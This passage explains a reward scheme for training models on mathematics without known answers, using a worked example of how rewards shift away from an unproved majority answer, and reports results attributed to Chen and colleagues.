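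When no proof turns up, the method lowers the reward for the most common answer and raises it for the others, with a larger increase for answers that came up more than once. Suppose five of eight attempts give one answer, two give a second and one gives a third. With the method's penalty setting at 1, the rewards are about −0.23 for each of the five, +0.49 for each of the two and +0.18 for the last. Before rounding, these rewards add up to zero, so the model still learns from the problem, by moving away from the unproved majority answer.

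Chen and colleagues report that models trained this way did better on mathematics than models trained with other methods that don't need known answers, and on a single attempt did about as well as models trained with known answers. Lowering the reward whenever a proof is missing penalises some correct answers, but training can tolerate this if the signal is good on average. Someone checking a single claim should treat a missing proof as an abstention and pass the claim on to the next check.
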